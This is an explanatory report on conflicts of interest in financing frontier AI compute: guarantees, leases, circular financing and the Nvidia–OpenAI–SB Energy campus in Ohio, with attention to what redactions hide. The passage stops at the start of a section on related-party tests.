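# Conflicts of interest and oversight in the financing of frontier AI compute

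## Who finances frontier AI compute and what a conflict of interest is

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their day. A handful of companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, develop them. These companies need enormous numbers of specialised chips to train the models and then run them for customers. The chips sit in data centres, large buildings with their own cooling and a heavy supply of electricity. The industry calls the chips, data centres and power together *compute*.

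Developers, the companies that build the models, rent much of their compute, often from firms that borrowed to buy it. Financing a single model may involve a chipmaker, a landlord, a cloud company, several banks, a few insurers and many bondholders. All of them count as financiers here because they lend, invest, lease or give guarantees so that somebody can build or use compute. Some hold more than one position, which can be a problem but often isn't. For example, a chipmaker may own shares in the company that buys its chips, and a large cloud company may guarantee the rent of a smaller one.

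### From chip to model

Chipmakers such as Nvidia design graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. Cloud companies buy them. The largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, are called hyperscalers. AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nscale, which the trade press calls "neoclouds", are smaller firms that rent out AI chips, often bought with borrowed money. A cloud company houses its chips in a building that it owns or leases from a data-centre owner. It rents computing capacity to a developer, which sells businesses and the public the use of its model.

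Goods move from the chipmaker towards the developer, and money should move the other way, starting with paying customers. Much of the money now in the chain came instead from lenders and investors who expect the customers to come later.

Until recently, the hyperscalers paid for compute mostly from their own cash. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle were on course to spend roughly $800 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027, according to Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel — and risk* (2026). Cash no longer covers all of that. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, found that a rising share of the spending was borrowed. Bonds, which are loans in tradable pieces, were the main source of borrowed money. The hyperscalers issued over $100 billion of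 them in 2025, most not due for more than five years.

Financing is harder for a data-centre owner, which must find the construction money before it has any rent. Lenders therefore look at the tenant. If a hyperscaler has signed a fifteen-year lease, the owner can borrow against it from a bank, which is in effect relying on the hyperscaler. The debt is divided into safer and riskier slices. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (funds that lend to smaller firms) and other private lenders hold the riskier slices. Loans that funds and insurers make outside the banks and the public bond market are called private credit.

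The borrower is often a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own one project and borrow against it. Insurance Journal (2026) describes the usual arrangement. Private investment firms and industry sponsors own the vehicle's shares and sell its debt directly to a small number of investors. The hyperscaler keeps a minority stake and commits to a long lease or to buying the capacity. Banks support the vehicle with funding lines. The debt belongs to the vehicle, so it doesn't appear on the hyperscaler's balance sheet, even though the hyperscaler's rent will repay it. BIS economists call this "shadow borrowing".

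AI cloud companies have weaker credit than hyperscalers and often borrow against the chips themselves. Chips make awkward collateral because a newer model can wipe out much of their resale value within a few years. A residual value guarantee can protect the lender. It is a promise to make up the difference if an asset turns out to be worth less than an agreed minimum. For example, a cloud company might borrow against a batch of GPUs, with the chipmaker guaranteeing that they will fetch at least $400 million in four years. If the borrower defaults and the lender sells the chips for $250 million, the chipmaker pays the missing $150 million. *美联储发布重磅报告* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经), reports that the Fed found GPU makers often give such guarantees. Nvidia announced a much larger version in August 2026. Axios reported that Nvidia had lined up six Wall Street firms to put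 together more than $500 billion for its customers' projects, and that Nvidia might support the residual value of up to 25% of a given project.

Guarantees can also cover rent. Google has backed the lease payments of Fluidstack, an AI cloud company, according to a partner at the law firm Clifford Chance.

The developer, at the end of the chain, pays for its capacity with whatever revenue it has from customers and covers the rest with investors' money. Some of those investors are also its suppliers. In a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that hyperscalers and large GPU producers had made over $100 billion of equity investments in AI labs and cloud start-ups (Barr, 2026, *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*, published by the Federal Reserve; passage reprinted in Richter, 2026).

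### How much money there is, and what the totals count

The best public totals come from the Fed's Financial Stability Report of 13 November 2026, a twice-yearly review of risks to the US financial system. It has a new section on borrowing for data centres, which Lichtenberg could not find in the previous five editions. The commitment figures come from seven companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle.

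| Amount | What it counts | Whose |
|---|---|---|
| Over $680 billion | Debt issued for advanced computing in 2026, up to October | All issuers |
| Over $1.1 trillion | Public debt for advanced computing still outstanding | All issuers |
| About $800 billion | Debt on the balance sheet | The seven companies |
| About $1 trillion | Leases signed but not yet begun, undiscounted | The seven companies |
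| Over $2 trillion | Take-or-pay contracts and guarantees, undiscounted | The seven companies |
| Close to $1 trillion | Exposure to technology firms, data-centre owners, computing vehicles, private credit and utilities | The largest US bank holding companies |

(A take-or-pay contract binds the buyer to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it.)

Borrowers issued $130 billion of such debt in all of 2023, and the 2026 figure is already about five times as large with two months of the year left. Advanced computing's share of investment-grade bond issuance by non-financial companies rose from less than 6% in 2023 to about 31% in 2026.

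Accounts of the report disagree on whether the headline figure of $3 trillion includes debt. Schroeder (2026), in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*, says that debt, guarantees and future leases together exceed $3 trillion. Lichtenberg leaves debt out, and reports that Barr did the same. The breakdown supports their version, because leases of about $1 trillion and contracts and guarantees of over $2 trillion already reach the total, and adding the companies' debt would bring it closer to $3.8 trillion. The accounts also differ on smaller points. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) describes the future leases as "approaching" $1 trillion, while Lichtenberg puts them above it. Barr expected the seven companies' debt to pass $800 billion before the end of the year, while EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank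 AI Exposure* (2026) puts it past that mark by the middle of 2026. These differences don't change the picture much, but they make the second digit of the figures unreliable.

The Fed warns that the $3 trillion and $800 billion figures are "not directly comparable" for several reasons, so adding them would not give the companies' true debt.

Future rent should be discounted before it is compared with debt, because a company can invest the money until each payment is due. If a company agrees to pay $10 billion a year in rent for fifteen years, the payments total $150 billion. At an interest rate of 6%, it would need about $97 billion today to cover them all, which is about a third less.

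Guarantees also differ from debt in that the guarantor may never pay anything. The Fed's total counts each promise at its maximum, as if every guaranteed chip had become worthless. And under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer gets electricity or computing capacity that it can use or perhaps resell, whereas a borrower has usually already spent the money.

Double counting can also inflate the totals. For example, a special-purpose vehicle might borrow $10 billion to build a data centre, with a bank supplying $3 billion of the loan and a hyperscaler signing a lease with $15 billion of rent over its life. The same building can then be recorded as $10 billion of debt issued, $3 billion of bank exposure and $15 billion of future lease payments, which add up to $28 billion for a $10 billion building.

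It would be just as wrong to value the commitments at zero. When demand for AI disappoints, chip prices are likely to fall and borrowers are likely to default, so a firm that had issued guarantees on chips would face many claims at once. The Fed, quoted by Schroeder, allowed for this when it warned that the big firms' exposure could be "substantially larger" than their balance sheets indicate.

The bank figure needs similar care because it includes lending to large technology firms and utilities, much of which banks would presumably have done without an AI boom. EconoTimes notes that the Fed still judged the banking system sound. In Richter's extracts, Barr was "less concerned about direct losses" because the debt behind the boom is still limited. He worried more about hedge funds that have borrowed heavily to hold shares and might all have to sell at once. In September and October, 87% of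 the market professionals surveyed by the New York Fed named AI as a risk to the financial system, compared with 50% in the spring. However, the survey covered only 23 people, and some of them had cyberattacks in mind.

### What makes a tie a conflict

A conflict of interest arises when someone has to exercise judgement on behalf of others and also has a personal interest that could bias that judgement. The conflict exists whether or not the interest affects the judgement. A judge whose brother is the defendant has a conflict even if she would have ruled fairly.

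Suppose a lending firm called Harbour manages pension savers' money and has used its own money to buy a fifth of the shares in an AI cloud company. The company is running out of cash and asks Harbour for a $100 million loan, which would come from the savers' money. With the loan, the business has an even chance of recovering. If it recovers, the savers get $110 million back and the company's shares are worth $60 million. If it doesn't, the loan and the shares are both worthless. The shares will also be worthless if Harbour refuses the loan.

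On average the savers get back $55 million of their $100 million, a loss of $45 million. Harbour's fifth of the shares would be worth $12 million in the good case, so Harbour gains $6 million on average from the loan. Leaving fees and reputation aside, Harbour does better by saying yes, because it holds the shares while the savers bear the loss on the loan. If it were lending its own $100 million, it would say no despite the shares, because it would bear the $45 million loss itself.

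The other terms that recur in this subject fit the same case.

*Arm's length* means on the terms that two unconnected parties would agree to. A lender with no shares in the company would need $200 million back in the good case to break even, but the company would have only $170 million in that case. Such a lender would therefore not make the loan at any interest rate. Real deals are seldom so clear, because nobody knows the odds.

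A *related party* is a person or firm tied to another by control, significant influence or common ownership. The exact definition varies between sets of rules, so Harbour and the cloud company may be related under one rule and unrelated under another, but Harbour has the same conflict of interest in both cases.

In *circular financing*, a supplier invests in a smaller firm, which spends the money on the supplier's chips or computing capacity. Suppose a chipmaker invests $1 billion in an AI cloud company, which then buys $1 billion of chips from it. The chipmaker gets its cash back, reports $1 billion of sales and holds shares in the cloud company, so in substance it has swapped chips for shares. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether the cloud company finds customers. Barr also counts guarantees on the resale value of chips as an indirect form of circular financing, because they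 too help customers buy from the guarantor. *Supplier financing* is the wider term for a seller lending to, investing in or guaranteeing the debts of its customer.

In *regulatory capture*, the regulator itself serves the firms it oversees at the public's expense. Theorists disagree about how much of this requires corruption and how much requires only long acquaintance. If a supervisor had to approve Harbour's loan and hoped to work for Harbour next year, the savers would lose their second safeguard.

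### Three ways a conflict can do harm

**Losses can fall on outsiders**, such as Harbour's savers. In compute finance, the outsiders may be the policyholders of a life insurer or the investors in a bond fund, several contracts away from the data centre. Lawyers at Quinn Emanuel warn that layered vehicles often separate economic risk from operational control and hide how much the technology companies have borrowed. When a chipmaker guarantees a loan, however, it moves losses from the lender to its own shareholders. The Fed noted that the largest firms might absorb losses in a downturn and spare the rest of the financial system, but that for the same reason they have more at stake than they appear to. A guarantee can therefore protect one group of outsiders by shifting losses to another, and anyone judging a deal has to identify both groups.

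**False signals and unfair terms.** If a supplier has paid for its customer's order, the order is weak evidence that anybody wants the product. Suppliers' stakes in their customers have built up over time to more than $100 billion, while the five biggest spenders were on course to spend roughly $800 billion in 2026 alone, so this circular equity can hardly account for most chip sales. It may support more spending than its face value, since a start-up with new equity can borrow on top of it, and it may fund nearly all of a particular start-up's purchases. In Richter's extracts, Barr argued that the investments are small for the firms that make them and "critical" for those that receive them, and that revenue from paying customers will eventually have to replace them.

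Rivals can suffer too. An AI cloud company with a powerful guarantor borrows more easily than an equally good one without. The guarantor may want something back: Google's support for Fluidstack may be partly a way to steer smaller clouds towards Google's chips, in the view of the Clifford Chance partner. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether a favoured customer got a special price, because buyers and sellers agree GPU rentals privately and rarely publish them, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. (It promotes its own index of rental prices, so it has a reason to find the existing information poor.)

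Conflicts of interest can weaken checks on safety. A developer sometimes has reason to delay a model, test it for longer, or stop a training run that is going wrong, and its financiers may lose money when it does. Under a take-or-pay contract, the developer owes payment whether or not it uses the chips, and a supplier that also owns shares in the developer benefits from both the sales and a rising valuation. Investors with votes, or creditors whom the developer cannot repay on time, are in a position to press for speed. This incentive doesn't show that anyone has acted on it. Ownership could also give financiers a reason to favor caution, since a large shareholder stands to lose a lot if the developer causes a disaster. The Fed's figures measure financial exposure, not who can influence a release.

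These harms can occur separately. A loan on market terms that causes no loss to outsiders might still give the lender a veto that it uses to hurry a release. An overpriced deal between two firms that risk only their own money may have no effect on safety. Checking the price of a deal therefore doesn't show whether the deal affects safety.

### Why honest firms form these ties

A financial tie is not in itself misconduct. Built In points out that circular financing is neither illegal nor new. In the late 1990s, telecom equipment makers lent their customers money to buy more equipment. The AI deals are far bigger, but size alone doesn't make them improper.

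One ordinary reason for a tie between lender and borrower is information. Suppose that Harbour, because it owns a fifth of the company, has seen the order book and knows that the chance of recovery is 95%, where outsiders would guess 50%. With everything else unchanged, the savers can now expect $104.5 million for their $100 million. The loan is good, and only a connected lender would have made it. Outsiders can't tell this case from the earlier one, because the shareholding, loan and interest rate are the same. Economists have had the same argument about banks that lent to their owners' firms, for instance in Mexico.

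Another reason is cheaper capital. According to the trade publication Capacity, investors in data centres prefer hyperscalers as tenants because their credit is easier to assess, and they often ask a weaker tenant for a guarantee from its parent company or from a hyperscaler. The guarantor may know the business and the hardware better than any bank. If it can carry the risk at a lower cost, the smaller firm pays less interest and no one is necessarily worse off.

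Firms also form financial ties to secure supply. A developer that cannot get chips cannot train its next model, and a chipmaker has to plan production before it knows who will buy. A long contract, with some shares or a guarantee attached, gives both some certainty. The sums involved also make outside financing hard to avoid. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that data centres will need just over $900 billion of financing a year by 2028, and argues that traditional instruments alone cannot supply it. Lawyers who draft the newer instruments are likely to favour that view, but the estimate is roughly in line with what the hyperscalers already spend.

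Another law firm, BCLP (2026), expects chipmaker-backed finance to help customers get scarce compute without using up their own balance sheets. It would still ask what the true source of repayment is in any such deal: the project's cash flow, the lease payments, the residual value of the chips or the support of a larger company. The supplier's shareholding may be harmless if the project's customers will repay the loan. If repayment depends only on the guarantee, the lender has in effect lent to the guarantor, and an outsider can learn very little from seeing the smaller firm named on the contract.

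## Tracing the ties between financiers and developers

The company that signs a lease or a loan isn't always the one whose money is at risk. In the larger compute deals, the same few firms also hold several roles, such as customer in one contract and part-owner in another. Tracing a deal means identifying all of these roles and the incentives each one creates.

### A procedure in three steps

The first step is to list every party. The developer, the building's owner, the chip supplier and the main lenders are easy to find. Advisers, electricity companies, public landowners and the affiliates that hold leases or buy power take longer. Press releases often name the advisers near the end, and the opening paragraphs of a contract usually identify the affiliates. If the list includes a special-purpose vehicle, it should also include whoever owns the vehicle and whoever has promised to pay its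 debts.

The next step is to list each party's other roles, whether as shareholder, supplier, customer, landlord, guarantor or director. Directors matter even if they own no shares, because someone who sits on one company's board and works for another may hear both sides of a negotiation. Each entry needs a size, a date and a status. A signed contract deserves more weight than a memorandum of understanding or a newspaper report of talks, and the amounts can change a lot between early talks and a signed contract. The list should include ties even if no related-party rule covers them.

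The next step is to identify who receives money and who pays it if the project succeeds, if the developer stops paying, and if the building is late. Most announcements describe only success. Delay needs separate attention because rent and guarantees often begin only when a building is ready, and until then someone has to cover the interest on the construction loans.

### What each kind of tie pays

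Shareholders get whatever is left after everyone else has been paid, which can be a lot if the project succeeds and is usually nothing if it defaults. Lenders get only their principal and interest, however well the project does, so they tend to worry about default more than shareholders do. If a project is late, the lender may earn extra interest, but only if the borrower can still pay.

A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. Suppose a firm holds warrants on 10 million shares at $20 each. If the shares reach $50, the warrants are worth $300 million. If the shares fall to $5, the firm won't use the warrants and loses only what it gave to get them.

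The guarantor of a loan receives something at the start and may face a large loss later. If the guarantor is financially strong, the lender also has less reason to examine the borrower.

Take-or-pay contracts move the risk of weak demand from the seller to the buyer, but they protect the seller only while the buyer is solvent. If payment starts on delivery, a delay hurts the seller too.

Exclusivity, the right to be a site's only supplier, brings in no cash itself. Its value depends on how many chips the site will use over its life. It can continue after the first tenant fails if the next tenant must also accept it.

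The incentives of common owners are harder to infer because they depend on the size of each stake. If an investor owns 80% of a landlord and 10% of its tenant, every extra dollar of rent gains the investor 80 cents through the landlord and costs it 10 cents through the tenant, before tax. It will want a high rent, and the tenant's other owners will pay most of it. An investor that owned the same percentage of both wouldn't care what the rent was.

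### The Ohio campus

A planned data-centre campus in Pike County, Ohio, involves almost all of these ties. Nvidia (2026) announced in a press release of 17 August 2026 that SB Energy would build, own and operate the campus and lease it to OpenAI for twenty years. The site includes federal land around a disused uranium plant. SB Energy is working there with the US Departments of Energy and Commerce and with AEP Ohio, an electricity company.

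SB Energy belongs to SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, according to *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, Reuters). OpenAI is both a tenant of SB Energy and a shareholder in it. SoftBank is also a large shareholder in OpenAI.

The landlord wanted a more creditworthy company to back the rent. In its quarterly report of 26 August, Nvidia (2026) disclosed that it had guaranteed part of the value of the leases, up to a total of $105 billion, and attached a redacted form of the guarantee. In the form, the landlord agrees to sign the lease "if and only if" Nvidia gives the guarantee.

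| Who | To whom | Tie | Size or term | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB Energy | OpenAI affiliate | Landlord | 20-year leases on about 4.25 gigawatts | Signed |
| Tenant's parent (name redacted) | SB Energy | Guarantor of the tenant | All obligations under the lease | In the published form |
| Nvidia | SB Energy | Residual value guarantor | Up to $105 billion in total | Signed |
| OpenAI | Nvidia | Promise to reimburse | Losses under the guarantees | Signed |
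| SB Energy | Nvidia | Exclusivity | Only Nvidia systems for at least 20 years, with limited exceptions | Signed |
| Nvidia | SB Energy | Shareholder | $1.5 billion | Announced |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | Shareholder | $30 billion | Announced |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | Chip supplier | Roughly $600 billion through 2030 | Nvidia's estimate, if the site expands |
| SoftBank | SB Energy | Owner | May put more equity into the campus | Owner now; new equity only reported |
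| SoftBank | OpenAI | Shareholder | Large stake | Held |
| OpenAI | SB Energy | Shareholder | Part of an earlier $1 billion from OpenAI and SoftBank | Held |
| Goldman Sachs | SB Energy | Financial adviser | Also a partner in Nvidia's financing platforms | Announced |

The guarantees cover land, power and shell, meaning the site and its buildings without the chips. Nvidia has promised the landlord a minimum value for each lease, not payment of all of OpenAI's rent. If OpenAI becomes insolvent or stops paying, Nvidia generally owes the difference between that minimum and whatever SB Energy recovers from a new tenant or a sale. Universal Asset Owners' *UAO daily brief* (2026) reprints the wording from Nvidia's filing of 17 August.

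The campus will open in nine phases. If the $105 billion were spread evenly, each phase would account for about $11.7 billion. If OpenAI abandoned one phase and SB Energy found a new tenant whose lease was worth $8 billion, Nvidia would owe the difference, about $3.7 billion. The actual amounts will vary, because Nvidia's exposure rises as each phase opens and falls as OpenAI pays its rent.

Nvidia also chooses what happens after a default. Under the form, it can take over the lease, have the landlord look for another tenant, have the site put up for sale, or let the lease end. It can also put off the decision for up to a year while it covers certain costs. Even before a default, the landlord and tenant may not amend the lease or the power contracts without Nvidia's written consent. Nvidia therefore has some control over a contract between two other companies, although its shareholding in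 either might be small.

If the project succeeds, SB Energy collects rent, OpenAI gets its computing capacity and SoftBank gains on both. Nvidia gains mainly by selling chips. In *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, a post answering critics, Nvidia says it expects each generation of its systems at the first 4.25 gigawatts to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue, and it expects the site to go through several generations of them.

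Nvidia's guarantee also ends if OpenAI earns a good enough credit rating, while the exclusivity clause lasts at least twenty years from the start of the lease. Nvidia might carry the risk for only a few years but keep exclusivity at the site for twenty. However, Nvidia blacked out the words after the exclusivity clause, so outsiders can't tell whether the clause depends on the guarantee staying in force.

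If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia can ask it for the money back. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* points out that this promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent. It would help more if OpenAI missed payments during a temporary cash shortage and later recovered.

An insolvency would also hurt the value of Nvidia's $30 billion of OpenAI shares and its future chip sales to the company. Exclusivity could add to Nvidia's losses, because a replacement tenant that prefers Google's or AMD's chips would not help unless Nvidia allowed those chips. Nvidia argues that its chips are so widely used that another tenant would be easy to find. This is plausible if only OpenAI gets into trouble, but much less so if demand for AI falls everywhere.

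SB Energy's lenders would be better placed because, for the guaranteed part of the site's value, they are in effect relying on Nvidia. Nvidia had $56.6 billion of cash and marketable debt securities in July 2026 and generated $24 billion from operations that quarter, so it could meet a large claim today. Lenders should ask what Nvidia's income would look like in the year OpenAI failed, and what would happen to their loan if OpenAI obtained a credit rating that ended the guarantee and then lost that rating.

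SoftBank is partly hedged against a default. Its OpenAI shares would lose value, but SB Energy would have a claim on Nvidia. The size of the hedge depends on how much of any payment SB Energy's lenders take first.

SB Energy and its backers bear the risk if the buildings are late. Nvidia's guarantee generally starts only with the lease, and Nvidia owes no shortfall payment until the building meets agreed conditions for being ready for service. Nvidia has a say in whether a building has met them, which is awkward because it would benefit from a finding that the building wasn't ready. The form includes a procedure for disputes about this, but Nvidia redacted it.

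OpenAI would go without the computing capacity it had planned on. Nvidia would lose chip sales, or at least wait longer for them, so it also has a reason to want the site finished on time.

Nvidia says in its post that the arrangement is not circular financing, because OpenAI will pay the lease. This is a fair point about the guarantee, since Nvidia pays nothing under it unless something goes wrong. The guarantee is still clearly supplier financing. Nvidia has also invested $30 billion in OpenAI, which buys Nvidia's chips, and that fits the ordinary meaning of circular financing. However, $30 billion is only 5% of the $600 billion in sales that Nvidia hopes to make to OpenAI by 2030, so most of the money would have to come from elsewhere.

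The guarantee also does not cover the chips, the most expensive part of the campus. One generation of them would cost more than the entire $105 billion cap. Rooprai and Bautzer's sources said even the financing of the site was unsettled when Nvidia signed. It would include equity, perhaps from SoftBank or a public offering of SB Energy shares, followed by loans and possibly bonds.

### From a letter of intent to a guarantee

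Nvidia's support for OpenAI has changed form twice in a year. In September 2025 the two companies announced a letter of intent under which OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages as the systems were installed. A letter of intent usually does not bind the parties to the main terms. In early 2026 Nvidia instead agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI's shares. The guarantee followed in August.

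The three arrangements require Nvidia to pay under different conditions. Under the letter of intent, it would have paid one gigawatt at a time as the project progressed successfully. Buying shares commits its money at the start, whatever happens afterwards, while the guarantee costs it cash only if things go badly. It would therefore be meaningless to add the three figures together or to treat the $105 billion as a replacement for the $100 billion.

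In late July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of roughly $250 billion for 10 gigawatts, and Nvidia's shares fell 5%, according to The Next Web. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) compares that report with the smaller signed figure.

Nvidia's guarantee fell less per gigawatt than in total, from $25 billion per gigawatt in the reported talks to $24.7 billion in the signed deal, so Nvidia seems mostly to have guaranteed a smaller part of the same site. The comparison is rough, because the 10 gigawatts in the reported talks may have been the power supply, which is enough for 8 gigawatts of computing equipment. If so, the reported figure was about $31 billion per gigawatt of equipment, and Nvidia reduced its guarantee per gigawatt by a fifth.

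Nvidia also has the option to extend its support to about another 3.8 gigawatts. At the same rate, that would add about $94 billion and bring the total close to $200 billion. Nobody has signed for the additional $94 billion, so it should be counted separately from the $105 billion.

Nvidia's investment in SB Energy has a similar history. Shortly before the announcement, The Information reported that Nvidia was considering investing as much as $3 billion, half of it on signing. Nvidia then announced that it would invest $1.5 billion "now". That wording is consistent with a second payment, but it isn't evidence that Nvidia has agreed to one.

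### Nscale, CoreWeave, AMD and Anthropic

Other deals use the same ties in different combinations.

Nvidia guaranteed up to $860.3 million of lease payments for **Nscale**, an AI cloud company, and received warrants in return. Nvidia profits from the warrants if Nscale's shares do well, but must pay the landlord if Nscale can't. It had already bought shares in Nscale in September 2025, so the guarantee and warrants increase its exposure to a company it also supplies. In Ohio, the main reward was exclusivity, which brings in chip sales even if the tenant's shares don't rise.

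Nvidia reported that its guarantees for AI cloud companies totaled $3.5 billion in July 2026. The companies had placed $712 million in escrow, an account controlled by a third party, as partial protection. If all the companies defaulted at once and the landlords recovered nothing, Nvidia's net loss would be about $2.8 billion.

**CoreWeave** buys chips from Nvidia, which also owns some of its shares and acts as its buyer of last resort. In September 2025, CoreWeave disclosed that Nvidia had agreed to buy capacity that other customers didn't want, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion that runs until April 2032. In early 2026, Nvidia announced that the two companies would work together on more than 5 gigawatts of capacity by 2030.

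Nvidia has since made similar commitments to other AI cloud companies, which it doesn't name. The cloud company buys Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia agrees to rent the capacity. If a customer offers a better price, the cloud company can sell to that customer instead, and Nvidia may get a share of the revenue. These commitments typically last six years and had reached $36 billion by July 2026.

Nvidia's promise to rent back unsold capacity is worth most to a cloud company when demand is poor. Suppose the company buys $1 billion of chips and customers fail to appear. Nvidia has already booked the $1 billion as a sale and must now rent capacity it may not need. The promise reduces the risk to the cloud company's lenders, but it also makes Nvidia's sales a less reliable measure of demand, because some of those chips may never have had an outside user.

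In October 2025 **AMD**, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, agreed to supply OpenAI with up to 6 gigawatts of chips and gave it warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. Usually the chip supplier takes a stake in the developer, rather than the reverse. OpenAI earns the warrants in stages as it buys chips and as AMD's share price reaches set targets. At a share price of $200, every 10 million shares would be worth $2 billion. The warrants are in effect a discount on the chips at the expense of AMD's other shareholders, who own a smaller percentage of the company once OpenAI uses them to buy shares.

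The warrants also give OpenAI an interest in AMD's share price, which tends to rise on news of large orders. OpenAI can't use AMD's chips in Ohio beyond the limited exceptions, so any orders that earn warrants will have to go mostly to other sites. AMD isn't a party to any of the Ohio contracts, so a list of the parties to those contracts would not show OpenAI's interest in AMD.

**Anthropic** relies on two chip suppliers, Broadcom and Google, to back debt raised for the chips and data centres it uses. Broadcom helps to design Google's AI chips and profits when Anthropic uses more of them. Google has more roles than anyone else in the arrangement. It owns shares in Anthropic, supplies it with chips and cloud services, and competes with it through the Gemini models. Google also supports Anthropic indirectly by guaranteeing the rent of Fluidstack, which builds data centres for Anthropic.

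Google has conflicting interests in Anthropic. As a shareholder and supplier, it gains when Anthropic grows, though some of that growth may take business from Gemini. If Anthropic failed, Google would lose money on its shares and guarantees but might gain customers and spare chips. Any assessment of Google's support has to consider all these interests, and its conclusion could change as the size of each position changes.

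Nvidia also announced an investment in Anthropic, so it owns shares in both Anthropic and its largest competitor, OpenAI. Common ownership can soften competition between rivals, but it can also be a hedge by a supplier that wants to sell chips to whoever wins. The shareholdings alone don't show Nvidia's motive, which depends partly on the rights that come with the shares.

### What "independent" means in Nvidia's financing platforms

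In August 2026, the six firms in Nvidia's $500 billion financing plan (Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR) signed memorandums of understanding to set up the platforms that would raise the money. Nvidia (2026) called these platforms "independent" in its results announcement. According to the joint release, Brookfield's *New Financing Platforms Turn*, the partnerships still depended on final agreements. The $500 billion is therefore an ambition, and should go in the table as a memorandum.

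Nvidia's quarterly report partly explains how the platforms would be independent. The six firms would provide the funding and underwrite it independently, which means they would judge the risk and decide the terms themselves. But Nvidia may still support the residual value of part of a project, up to the 25% that Axios reported, so it might share the losses.

How much a platform can lose depends heavily on how Nvidia shares the losses. Suppose a platform finances $1 billion of chips, Nvidia supports a quarter of their expected resale value, and they eventually sell for $200 million less than expected. If Nvidia has agreed to cover the first $250 million of losses, it pays the whole $200 million and the platform loses nothing. If it has agreed to cover a quarter of any loss, it pays $50 million and the platform loses $150 million. A platform whose first losses are covered has little reason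 to worry about a moderate fall in chip prices, even if its analysts are independent.

Goldman Sachs advised SB Energy on the Ohio deal, which Nvidia announced a week after the platforms. There is nothing improper about that, and large banks often work for several companies in the same industry. But a firm that hopes for years of deals and fees from Nvidia's customers has some reason not to turn down an early project, even if Nvidia owns no part of the firm and never asks for a favour.

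The source of the platforms' money would also need tracing. Apollo owns the retirement insurer Athene, and KKR owns the insurer Global Atlantic. If either firm used insurance money, policyholders would have a stake in how carefully it had judged the loans, despite having no part in the choice. The joint release doesn't commit any particular pool of money.

To test a platform's independence, an examiner could therefore check whether it has ever rejected a project that Nvidia wanted, what share of the losses it would bear, and whether its managers earn their fees from making loans or from getting them repaid. None of this can be known until the platforms begin lending. After that, an examiner may learn more from the projects they reject than from the ones they approve.

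### Where the trail ends

Private funds are one obstacle to tracing these ties because their investors may not be publicly named, even when their managers are. A pension fund could hold Nvidia shares, invest in a private fund that lends to SB Energy, and own a small stake in OpenAI through a third manager, and no single contract would show all three positions. In July 2026, Nvidia held $3.3 billion of investments in what its quarterly report calls "infrastructure financiers". It didn't name them, so outsiders can't check whether any of them lends to Nvidia's customers alongside it.

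In the same report, Nvidia estimates that one "AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting capacity from cloud companies that buy Nvidia's chips. The company is probably OpenAI, which uses that phrase to describe itself, but Nvidia doesn't name it or give the amount. Nvidia also reports its $99 billion of equity investments only as a total, without a list that would let readers match each investment to a customer.

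Layered vehicles can also make it hard to tell which loans a problem would affect. Nvidia signed several guarantees in Ohio, and their form refers to a landlord, its affiliates, a separate "Power Affiliate" that buys the electricity, a tenant and the tenant's parent, each of which may have its own lenders. A bank that lends to one landlord company needs to know whether trouble at another phase of the campus could affect its loan. That depends on contracts between the vehicles, most of which are not public.

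The redactions in the guarantee cover some of the most important terms:

- The formula for what Nvidia owes after a default, and the schedule of minimum values that goes with it.
- The credit rating that would release Nvidia from the guarantee.
- The detailed terms of Nvidia's choices after a default.
- Several other events that would end the guarantee altogether.

The form also defines the landlord's annual rate of return, but the visible text never uses the term. One of the hidden formulas may use it. If so, Nvidia could be protecting part of SB Energy's profit as well as its costs, which would make the guarantee considerably more generous to SoftBank. The definition might equally be there to limit what the landlord can claim, and the published pages don't show which.

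Nvidia also left the lease and a related letter agreement out of the filing. The guarantee ends if the tenant terminates the lease in line with its terms, so a lender has to read the lease to see whether OpenAI can leave early. Nvidia gave the guarantee in exchange for promises in the letter agreement. According to the form, potential investors in the site and potential buyers may learn that the guarantee exists, but they need Nvidia's written consent to see its terms.

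Companies have ordinary reasons to keep some of this private. Nvidia, for example, wouldn't want future landlords to know exactly how much it had conceded to an earlier one. Nvidia certified that the information it redacted was confidential and "not material", which in securities law means too minor to matter to a reasonable investor. That judgement concerns investors in Nvidia, which makes almost $60 billion in profit a quarter, and a bank with half its capital in one Ohio building could reasonably find the same clause decisive.

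A lender, director or supervisor with power over a deal can require the lease, the letter agreement, the unredacted guarantee and a list of each vehicle's owners before approving it. Outsiders have to record what they can't see as "unknown" and work with limits. In Ohio, even the limit needs to be treated with care, because Nvidia reports a total cap of $105 billion, but the form limits its liability under each guarantee to a scheduled amount plus an item whose name Nvidia redacted. Outsiders can't check how that item fits under the cap.

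## Deciding which ties count as related and what must be disclosed

Nvidia may have to pay up to $105 billion if OpenAI stops paying rent in Ohio, but the two companies are probably not related parties under US accounting rules. The label matters because a company must report transactions with related parties separately, and can't describe their terms as arm's length unless it can prove they are. The rules for dealings between unrelated firms are looser, although a company must disclose a guarantee this large whoever benefits from it.

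### The tests

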